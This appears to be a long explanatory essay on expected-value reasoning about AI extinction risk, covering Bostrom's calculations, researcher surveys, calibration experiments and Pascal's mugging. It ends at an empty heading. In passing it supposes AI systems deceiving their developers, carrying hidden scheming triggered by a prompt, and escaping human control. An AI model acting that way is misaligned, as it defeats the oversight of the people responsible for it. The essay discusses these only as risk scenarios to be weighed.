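# Small probabilities, enormous stakes: why arguments about AI risk persuade some people and strike others as overconfident

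## The form of the argument and the numbers it needs

Many people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence justify that work by multiplying the harm AI could do in the worst case, which may be the death of everyone, by how likely they think that case is. The harm is so large that the result is large even when the probability is modest. Some readers find this argument nearly obvious, and others think it makes guesses look like calculations. The disagreement is partly about decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and it is older than today's AI systems.

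### Expected value and subjective probability

The multiplication yields an expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take seat belts as an example. Suppose, in round numbers, that a fatal crash would take forty years off a driver's life, that the lifetime chance of one is 1 in 100, and that a belt prevents half of such deaths. The expected gain from wearing a belt is then forty years times 1/100 times 1/2, which is a fifth of a year, or 73 days. Buckling up for three seconds, four times a day for sixty years, takes about three days in total. Wearing a belt is therefore worthwhile, even though it makes no difference on nearly every trip.

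*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) sets out a standard defence of choosing by expected value, which appeals to the long run. Over enough independent risky choices, someone who always picks the highest expected value will almost certainly do better than someone who follows another rule. This defence fits extinction, which happens to a species at most once, less well than it fits driving, where millions of drivers together make enough of these choices.

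Unlike the crash figure, the probability in the AI argument can't come from counting past cases. It is a subjective probability: a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum essay *the basic case for doom* splits the question into four premises, gives them probabilities of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, and multiplies these to get about 6%. The writer would still bet on survival, and offers the 6% only as a rough indication of the order of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so one in a thousand and one in a million are three orders of magnitude apart.

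A single outcome can hardly confirm or refute a forecast of 6%. But with many forecasts, we can check a person's calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If they are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy warrants, whether about something happening or about it not happening.

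The argument also needs a definition of catastrophe. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A future in which machines permanently control people could therefore count, even if nobody died. People in the field often ask each other for their "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the outcome and deadline they have in mind vary.

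### Three numbers

With these terms, the argument for any particular piece of work on AI risk takes this form:

**expected value of the action = size of the loss × probability of the catastrophe × share of that probability the action removes**

In the seat belt example, the three numbers were forty years, 1 in 100 and one half. Multiplying the last two gives 1 in 200, which is the difference-making probability, the probability that the action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

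"Reducing the risk by 20%" can mean a relative or an absolute reduction, and the two are easily confused. The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes them in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). If the risk starts at 30%, a relative reduction of 20% removes a fifth of it, leaving 24%, while an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points leaves 10%. The third number in the formula is a relative reduction, while the difference-making probability is an absolute one.

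### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known use of the formula is in Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which combines the second and third numbers into one absolute reduction in risk. The paper starts with a case Bostrom considered conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8, would then save 10^8 lives in expectation, the same expected value as saving a hundred million people.

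Bostrom then drops the conservative assumptions, under which humanity never settles space and no minds run on computers. The larger calculation goes as follows.

1. A technologically mature civilisation might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives.
2. Allow only a 1% chance that this figure is right: 10^52 × 10^-2 = 10^50 lives in expectation.
3. Reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point: 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20.
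4. Multiply: 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom himself gives a different total, a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about the mismatch in a thread titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Another suggested that Bostrom might have meant the old British billion, a million million, but the totals still don't match, because the inputs then give 10^24 and his sentence gives 10^26. With the ordinary billion, Bostrom understated the result by a factor of ten billion.

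The slip doesn't change the conclusion, as a comparison with an ordinary charity shows. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one life from malaria, so a billion dollars would save about 200,000. With 10^50 lives at stake, a billion-dollar project against extinction would match the bed nets if it lowered the risk by 2 × 10^-45. When the first number is this large, almost any values for the other two will still rank the project above the bed nets.

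Tarsney points out that the argument would have us pass up enormous good in the present for a chance of success as small as 10^-30. This bothers people, and even hardened utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, may balk at it. Tarsney thinks it is not irrational to take the long shot, but that nobody is obliged to. People feel a similar discomfort about Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone extracts a payment by promising a vast benefit that is almost certainly fictitious. A dispute in 2015 centered on whether anyone can tell such tiny probabilities apart.

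The result also depends heavily on the estimated number of future lives. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry estimates about 10^30 lives in expectation, twenty orders of magnitude below Bostrom's discounted figure.

| Lives at stake | Value of lowering the risk by 10^-20 | Reduction worth one life |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 (Bostrom, Earth only) | one ten-thousandth of a life | 10^-16 |
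| 10^30 (Newberry) | ten billion lives | 10^-30 |
| 10^50 (Bostrom, 10^52 at 1%) | 10^30 lives | 10^-50 |

In the top row, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth almost nothing. Larger reductions still look very valuable there, but the claim that any reduction is enough, however small, depends on assuming a space-faring future.

Thorstad raises a different objection, which applies even to the conservative case. The 10^16 lives are spread over ten million centuries, and humanity has to survive each century to reach the next. For even a 10^-8 chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk per century must stay below about two in a million. Many of the people who make the argument put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. On their own figures, the supposedly tiny reduction would mean making each century about a hundred thousand times safer. Bostrom's multiplication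 still holds largely as written if the danger is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, because the present century is then the one obstacle. Thorstad's paper mostly sets this possibility aside.

### The version about people now alive

Most advocates of AI safety today, however, put the probability at several percent or more, and their argument needs to count only people already alive. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, argues in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that even a 1% chance of human extinction would be worth taking very seriously. It does not claim to know the probability and stresses that researchers' opinions vary widely.

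Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of that range. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked them how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In the 2023 round, the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

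Some people inside the AI companies give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes. Averaging these estimates would make little sense because they have different deadlines and conditions.

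If the catastrophe is treated, for simplicity, as the death of all 8.3 billion people now alive, the survey figure of 5% gives an expected loss of 415 million lives. That total excludes future generations, and 5% is not a tiny probability. A government that thought a pandemic had a 5% chance of killing everyone would presumably act.

But the third number now matters a great deal. A project that removes a millionth of the risk saves 415 lives in expectation, so at bed-net prices it is worth funding only if it costs less than about $2 million. If it removes a billionth, the limit falls to about $2,000. Misjudging the effect of the work by a factor of a thousand would not change the conclusion in Bostrom's version, but here it can turn a bargain into a waste of money. Someone can accept that the danger is real and still doubt that a given grant or career does much to reduce it.

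There is little evidence on that third number. 80,000 Hours points out that few people work on the problem. It estimated about 300 in 2022 and now guesses a few thousand, while a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees. Other things being equal, an additional capable person should make more difference in such a small field. But most respondents to the 2023 survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and a lot of work on a hard problem may produce little progress.

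Counting only living people has another effect, and it can cut against caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when it would be in their interest to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, life expectancy goes up whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. That holds for any risk below about 97%. Should the new medicine add only twenty years, the threshold drops to a third. Bostrom does not conclude that everyone should rush. Many settings of the fuller model favour moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and the paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Still, the contrast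 with 2013 is sharp. The unborn made almost any reduction in risk worth having, and without them even a large risk can be worth running. (A 5% risk can be worth running and worth paying to reduce, as with surgery.)

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Two overlapping communities did much to develop these arguments. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a web forum whose members try to reason with explicit probabilities and correct for known biases. AI was a concern there from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the forum's founders, was already the leading figure at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that dates from 2000 and did early work on how to build a "friendly" AI. The other community is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Much of its early work focused on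 global poverty. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. But comparing causes by lives saved per dollar leads naturally to the question of how many lives would be lost in an extinction. Ord also worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some effective altruists adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

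### Two reactions

In September 2026 the argument reached a much wider public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% followed. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

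Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported both responses. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the most likely outcome was that everyone on the planet would die. Most people who are persuaded by the argument put the chance much lower. They reason that even a chance of one in ten, or one in a hundred, is far more than anyone would accept from an aircraft or a power station, and that anyone who ignores the danger assumes a much lower number without having shown it to be correct.

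Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to this kind of claim on the grounds that scientific claims must be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Such critics consider a percentage based on no past cases and no agreed mechanism to be a feeling, and think that multiplying it by eight billion lives, or by 10^52, makes it seem more authoritative than it is. They call the people who state such numbers overconfident, and those people often say the same of anyone who is sure the danger is negligible.

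## Whether anyone can tell one tiny probability from another

The complaint that these numbers are feelings written as figures goes back at least to the summer of 2015, when Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who shared most of effective altruism's aims, attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View. He came away worried, largely about the movement's focus on AI. His article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), drew a reply from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex many rationalists read. Matthews has since changed his mind about a good deal, as the title of his *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) suggests, but his 2015 argument doesn't depend on who was right about AI.

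### Two numbers, forty-eight orders of magnitude apart

People at the conference told Matthews that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk would do more good than fighting poverty, because 10^52 future people were at stake. He thought this reasoning could justify almost anything. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes his example of a wizard who says humanity will die out unless someone pays $10 for a magic spell. Even if there is only a minute chance that the wizard is telling the truth, the $10 saves 10^32 lives in expectation.

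Matthews also had a more exact complaint. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The gift might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, or it might lower it by 10^-65. Multiply each by the number of future lives:

- 10^52 × 10^-17 = 10^35 lives, which makes the gift a brilliant one.
- 10^52 × 10^-65 = 10^-13 lives, or a ten-trillionth of one person.

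He had no faith that anybody understood the risk well enough to say which was right, and he thought the case for the donation required exactly that. (Alexander, counting the zeroes in the article, read the smaller figure as 10^-66, and a week later he was quoting it as 10^-67. Matthews's own product implies 10^-65. The number drifted by a factor of a hundred and nobody's argument changed, which is a small point in Matthews's favour.)

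### The tornado, the meteorite and the lottery tickets

In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Alexander answers that we do know which number is wrong, because nobody should ever use 10^-66 for something like this. He illustrates how small that number is with a story. A lead researcher is about to press the key that starts a hostile superintelligence when a tornado sucks him into the sky, a meteorite knocks him onto a nearby roof, and a terrorist bomb destroys the building. A sheet of newspaper settles on his corpse. It reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and its winning lottery numbers match the ticket in the pocket of the researcher, who had won the same lottery the week before.

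| Event | Alexander's figure | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A tornado picks the researcher up | 10^-12 | per second |
| A meteorite hits him | 10^-16 | per second |
| A terrorist bomb blows him up | 10^-15 | per second |
| Trump faces Sanders in the election | 10^-4 | one-off |
| The election ends in a tie | 10^-2 | one-off |
| He wins the lottery twice running | 10^-16 | one-off |

The exponents add up to 65, so the product is 10^-65, as Alexander says. Anyone who thinks 10^-66 is a reasonable figure for the donation is therefore claiming that this story is ten times as likely as the donation working. Matthews's own figure, which makes the two equally likely, is hardly more reasonable.

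The table mixes rates per second with one-off chances, so multiplying them gives the probability that all three disasters happen within one particular second. No one would expect a donation to take effect in one particular second. Over a minute, each disaster is sixty times as likely, and the product rises by a factor of 216,000 to about 2 × 10^-60. If the disasters can happen at any time in an eighty-year life, it rises to about 2 × 10^-37.

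Some of the inputs also look wrong. A rate of 10^-12 per second is about one in 30,000 per year. At that rate, tornadoes would carry off about ten thousand Americans a year, but they kill fewer than a hundred in a typical year. Alexander's essay warns against assigning probabilities that are too small, yet it gave a contest between Trump and Sanders one chance in ten thousand. That was probably too low, since within a year Trump had won the Republican nomination and Sanders had come second in the Democratic race.

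None of this justifies the 10^-66 estimate. The tornado correction makes the story less likely by a few orders of magnitude, but the timing correction can make it more likely by more than twenty. The more likely the story is, the less reasonable it is to rank the donation below it.

Defenders of AI safety work reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Matthews had said he was unsure whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, and whether AI systems might turn out to be mere tools. But being unsure of a claim means giving it a middling probability. To reach 10^-65 by combining doubts, he would need sixty-five independent reasons the donation might fail, each with a 90% chance of being right.

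### What the reply leaves open

Ruling out 10^-66 does not establish 10^-17. The two are nearly fifty orders of magnitude apart, and the tornado story doesn't help us choose between, say, 10^-20 and 10^-40. Whether the choice matters depends on how many lives are at stake. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life, $1,000 spent on bed nets saves a fifth of a life, so the gift to MIRI does equally well when the probability that it makes the difference, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, is 0.2.

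| Lives at stake | Probability at which $1,000 matches bed nets |
|---|---|
| 10^52 (Bostrom, undiscounted) | 2 × 10^-53 |
| 10^30 (Newberry) | 2 × 10^-31 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom, Earth only) | 2 × 10^-17 |
| 8.3 billion (people now alive) | 2.4 × 10^-11 |

Alexander's argument is strong in the top row, where a person has to put the probability below 10^-52 to prefer the bed nets. In the bottom row, Matthews's "brilliant" figure of 10^-17 is more than a million times too small to beat the bed nets. The donor in that row needs to know whether $1,000 buys more or less than one chance in forty billion of saving everyone, and the tornado story doesn't help them work that out.

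Matthews was not quite right, though, that the argument requires someone to pick the correct number, because an expected value can be averaged over many candidates. Suppose a donor knows only that the probability is between 10^-65 and 10^-17, and gives each of the 49 whole-number exponents an equal chance. The average probability is then about 2 × 10^-19, and with 10^52 lives at stake, the gift still saves an expected 2 × 10^33 of them. Nearly all of that total comes from the roughly one-in-fifty chance that 10^-17 is right. The result therefore depends on where the donor decides the range begins. If the largest candidate were 10^-30 instead, the answer would drop by about thirteen orders of magnitude.

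Averaging also doesn't settle whether a donation raises or lowers the risk. Matthews pointed out that the obvious way to work on AI risk is to do more AI research, which might bring the danger closer. If a $1,000 donation is as likely to raise the risk by 10^-17 as to lower it by the same amount, the expected benefit is zero, however many people might live in the future. Not knowing the direction of the effect is a harder problem for the donor than how small the probability is, and calling very small probabilities absurd doesn't solve it.

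Alexander had a sound reason for thinking that rough, partly invented numbers can settle a question. In his example from *Stop Adding Zeroes*, 80,000 Hours estimated that an average doctor saves about 4 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) annually through medical work. If the doctor gave a tenth of a $150,000 salary to an effective charity, the donation would save about 300. Even if the first figure were fifty times too low, the donation would still save more. The comparison holds because the gap is 75-fold and nobody seriously thinks the error is bigger. But for the donation to MIRI, the range of uncertainty Matthews proposed is vastly wider than any gap a donor could hope to find.

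Alexander also challenged anyone inclined to accept 10^-66 by pointing to asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly well, and it is far higher than 10^-66. The same argument about future lives applies to asteroids, which is a problem for people who reject it only because they find AI far-fetched. However, the chance of an impact is different from the chance that spending a particular $1,000 would prevent one.

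### A million predictions

Alexander thought the AI risk movement rarely relied on such small probabilities anyway. His follow-up essay a week later was about a different number, the probability of the danger itself. The Global Priorities Project had published an online calculator where users chose how likely dangerous superintelligence was within a century, and the lowest option was 0.01%. People complained that they wanted to enter one in a million, or one in a billion. One commenter put the probability of even human-level AI this century at about one in a million or less.

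He asked what such confidence commits a person to. A well-calibrated person who gives something one chance in a million should be able to make a million similar predictions and be wrong about once. At twenty-five to a page, a million predictions about what technology will not do in the next hundred years would fill twenty-seven books the length of *War and Peace*. The record of such predictions is poor. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

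The test appeared before the essay, in Yudkowsky's *Infinite Certainty* (2008), where the million statements must be "equally fraught". Saying them aloud, one every twenty seconds for sixteen hours a day, would take about a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could be 99.99% sure even that 53 is prime, because a person making ten thousand claims of that sort would be wrong more than once.

Other rationalists thought this went too far, and they had a point. Anyone can check that 53 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Yudkowsky's essay alludes to a game in which one man bet his opponent $100 on each of a string of small primes, and won when the tired opponent vouched for 51, which is 3 × 17. The opponent got 51 wrong because he had stopped checking, which doesn't show that he was wrong to be sure about 7. Similarly, a person may have one extremely safe claim even if they could never produce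 a million equally safe ones.

Yudkowsky had this difficulty himself with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. He said a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He admitted that these two judgements were inconsistent, and he had no way to reconcile them.

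So the test can't set an upper limit on confidence. It is more useful for asking which other claims resemble this one and how those turned out. "There will be no human-level AI this century" belongs with Rutherford's and Wright's remarks, not with the claim that 53 is prime.

### People who say they are nearly certain

Alexander also appealed to experiments. People who say they are 99% sure of an answer are wrong about 20% of the time, he wrote. Those who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 are wrong 15% of the time. Those who put it at one in a million are wrong 5% of the time, which is fifty thousand times as often as they expect.

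These figures probably come from 1977 work by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. According to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people in the first experiment answered hundreds of two-option general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and stated their confidence between 50% and 100%. When they said 100%, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

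The second experiment used odds because some people might misunderstand percentages. The researchers showed people pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and asked which killed more Americans and what odds they would put on being right.

| Stated odds of being right | Share right if well calibrated | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | close to 75% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
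| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% or more | 85–90% |

People were fairly accurate at odds up to 3 to 1. Above that, their confidence rose but their accuracy barely changed until the very highest odds. The error rate of 10% to 15% across the bottom row is higher than Alexander's 5%, which could hold only for the answers nearest a million to one.

The researchers then tried to get rid of the effect. They gave people a twenty-minute lecture on odds, with a chart, but people still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when they should have said about 5 to 1. They also offered real bets on answers that people had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Thirteen of nineteen people accepted, and all thirteen would have lost money if the experimenters had collected.

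These results don't show that "one in a million" generally means 5%. The experimenters chose the questions, each with two options, and some exploited common confusions, such as mistaking absinthe for amethyst. Other psychologists have since shown that overconfidence can shrink, disappear or even reverse under different conditions. It is worst on hard questions, and people are often underconfident on easy ones. Plous also notes that weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players show little or no overconfidence, since they soon find out whether they were right. And if every improbable claim had at least a 5% chance of being true, so would the wizard's, and paying $10 for his spell would do more expected good than any other charitable donation.

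The experiments do support the more modest claim that people can't tell from a feeling of near-certainty alone whether their chance of being wrong is one in a hundred or one in a million. This applies equally to those who rule out catastrophe on a feeling and those who feel sure it is coming. Neither group gets the regular feedback that helps weather forecasters correct their confidence.

A later survey about AI supports the same point, and it helps Matthews more than Alexander. Researchers asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. They then asked people from the same sample to give the probability as a "1-in-X" chance, after showing them examples such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000). With the new wording and the examples, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000. The researchers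 did not repeat the comparison with specialists, who may have firmer views.

### Lotteries and dartboards

Alexander knew that his test had exceptions. Anyone can say with great confidence that a particular lottery ticket will lose. They can even write out the million predictions (Aaronson of Alabama will not win, Abramowitz of Alaska will not win, and so on), and at most one will be false.

He compared the situation to darts. Only an astonishing player can claim a one-in-a-million chance of missing the red when it covers half the board, but a beginner can claim it when red covers all but a millionth. For the same reason, the two possible answers to a question don't automatically deserve 50% each. "This religion is true" and "it is not" are two answers, but the second covers every rival religion and every possibility nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky uses "privileging the hypothesis" to mean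 the error of singling out one possibility among a great many without evidence for that one in particular. The wizard's claim is an example, because nothing suggests that his spell, out of everything a person could spend $10 on, is the thing that would prevent human extinction.

The difficult part is deciding which outcomes to treat as equally likely. About 150 million Americans were eligible to be president in 2016, but polls already showed that Hillary Clinton was a leading candidate. Alexander points out that it would be ridiculous to conclude that her chance was one in 150 million.

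The two sides of the AI debate divide the board differently. To a sceptic, extinction by machine is one small and elaborate patch among all the ways the century could go. Many of the people who worry about AI think that most of the goals a superintelligence might have would leave no room for humans, which makes survival the small patch. Deciding who is right takes evidence about how AI systems actually acquire their goals, which the metaphor can't provide.

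The lottery exception also bears on Matthews's original question. If the world spends $10 billion on AI safety, that is ten million gifts of $1,000, and very few of them can be decisive. Someone who predicted of each gift that it would not prevent extinction would hardly ever be wrong. So it is normal for a single donation to have a tiny chance of preventing extinction, even when the catastrophe itself is likely.

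The donor also doesn't have to sense how tiny the probability is, because they can calculate it by division. Suppose $10 billion would cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%. Each $1,000 then cuts it by 5 × 10^-10 on average, and does about twenty times better than bed nets even counting only people now alive. If the $10 billion would cut the risk only to 4.999%, each $1,000 cuts it by 10^-12 and does about twenty-four times worse than bed nets. Nobody can tell those two tiny numbers apart by intuition. But people can use evidence about research and politics to argue about what $10 billion would achieve. That question is hard, but it involves quantities of ordinary size, and it makes a better reply to Matthews than the tornado does.

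### Long stories and the models behind them

Some critics think people now warn against overconfidence too readily. In *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, Brian Chau objects to people who doubt every particular story of AI catastrophe but keep a general worry of a few percent, as if nothing large and unprecedented could be given a probability below 1%. He argues that probabilities in big systems often approach 0 or 1. The chance that twenty coins all land heads is under one in a million, and for forty coins it is under one in a trillion. A story in which many separate things must all go wrong can deserve a probability that low.

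The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on treating each step as a coin flip. If twenty steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about one in a million, but if each has a 90% chance, it is 12%. Unlike coin flips, the steps of a catastrophe may also depend on one another. An AI system clever enough to deceive its developers is probably clever enough for several of the later steps too.

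There may also be many routes to catastrophe. A reader of Chau's essay listed a few: a system trained towards the wrong goal, a malicious person who deliberately builds a destructive one, and a prompt that triggers a model's hidden scheming. A hundred separate routes at one in 10,000 each would add up to about 1%. The same reader wondered whether there were good reasons for each of those small numbers or only a reluctance to write zero. Chau would suspect reluctance, and that seems right when nobody can give a reason specific to the route.

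He also notes that past scientific and industrial revolutions brought a burst of progress and then diminishing returns, and that none came near producing a superintelligence. This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but a handful of cases can't support a figure like one in a million. NASA had launched the space shuttle twenty-four times before *Challenger* exploded on the twenty-fifth launch. Plous reports that NASA's official estimate had been one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. By the end of the programme, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

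The main reply to Chau is that NASA lacked a trustworthy model behind the number. In an earlier essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. He says nobody should be that confident, even with no other information, because more than once in a billion times a programmer leaves a bug in the code or a staffer swaps the two candidates' figures. The chance of losing then comes almost entirely from the possibility that the model is broken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same argument about scientists' estimates of catastrophic risk.

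Cosmic rays have caused collisions similar to the collider's for billions of years without destroying anything, and from this some commenters on LessWrong put the chance of disaster at around 10^-22 or 10^-25. The physicists who examined the collider's safety had already found a gap in that argument, because black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones made in the collider might not. They had closed the gap with a different argument about white dwarf stars, and the collider was safe. But anyone who was 99% confident in the first argument could use it to cut their estimate by a factor of a hundred at most. Alexander exempts lotteries from this rule because a mistake about how the lottery works is as likely to hurt a given player as to help.

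The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda made a version of this reply, arguing that however large the system, the person thinking about it is small and fallible. Nanda is a firm atheist, but he wouldn't put the chance of changing his mind as low as 10^-20. Chau answers that such reasoning suits theology better than machine learning, where a critic ought to name the flaw in the evidence. That is a fair demand on someone who wants to raise an estimate from one in a thousand to one in ten. It is weaker against someone who only doubts an estimate of one in a trillion, because arguments turn out to be flawed far more often than that. The flaws are usually found after people have stopped checking for them.

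If someone admits that their argument for a tiny probability might be wrong, how much they should raise their estimate depends on what they would have believed without the argument. In a two-person election, they would have given each candidate roughly a 50% chance. People don't agree on a starting point for human extinction by AI, so two people can distrust the same argument equally and still reach estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude.

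## Whether the argument rests on tiny probabilities, and what follows if it does

Critics who call AI safety work a "Pascal's mugging" doubt that a tiny probability should count for anything, which is a separate question from how small it is. They suspect that reasoning has gone wrong once an enormous prize can outweigh any chance, however small, and they think the case for working on AI depends on this kind of reasoning.

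### The mugger's offer

The name "Pascal's mugging" plays on Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any worldly sacrifice. A common objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* presents a version without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it.

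The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is far larger.

In "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused, where the arrows are a compact notation for enormous numbers. The example exposes a problem with a standard way of assigning probabilities, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to write it down. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But adding another arrow takes only a few bits, and it increases the number of victims by a vastly larger factor than it lowers the probability. A person would probably dismiss the threat, but an AI system that weighed outcomes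 by these probabilities would pay the stranger, and Yudkowsky had no satisfactory fix.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the man would pay him back tenfold. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal replies that he finds such a large promise much harder to believe. The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. So the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days:

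10^18 days × 10^-16 = 100 days, minus the one day the wallet is worth = 99 days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

His earlier answer was better. If a promise ten times as large is always at least ten times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. The 2025 LessWrong post *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* describes a reason to expect this, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson. When the fate of N people depends on one decision, at most a handful of them can be making it, so anyone's prior chance of being the person who decides is roughly 1 in N. But someone who starts from odds of one in 3^^^^3 could never see enough evidence to change their mind, even if the mugger really had the powers.

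### High stakes and low probabilities

Bostrom's 2013 calculation with 10^52 future lives has the same structure as the mugger's offer, and Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) makes the resemblance explicit. In Balfour's dialogue, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than on magic. If buying the pint had one chance in 10^40 of saving 10^52 lives, it would save a trillion lives in expectation.

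People who work on AI risk usually reply that their probabilities are much higher than that. Yudkowsky gave the general form of this reply in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). One of his examples was cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. People notice that a possible payoff of a thousand years of life would justify the cost even if the chance were tiny. They then conclude that the chance is tiny, which doesn't follow. Pascal's wager fails because any particular god is very improbable and because other gods might punish the same belief, not because the reward is so large.

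The reply works against people who treat any large number as a trick. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* defends an earlier argument that even a 10% chance that insects feel intense pain would matter a great deal. Many readers had called that argument a Pascal's mugging. The post responds that, by their standard, Russian roulette would be fine so long as the gun had more than ten chambers. Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the term because people used it whenever a high-stakes appeal made them feel pressured, whether or not the probability was low.

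### The chance of making a difference

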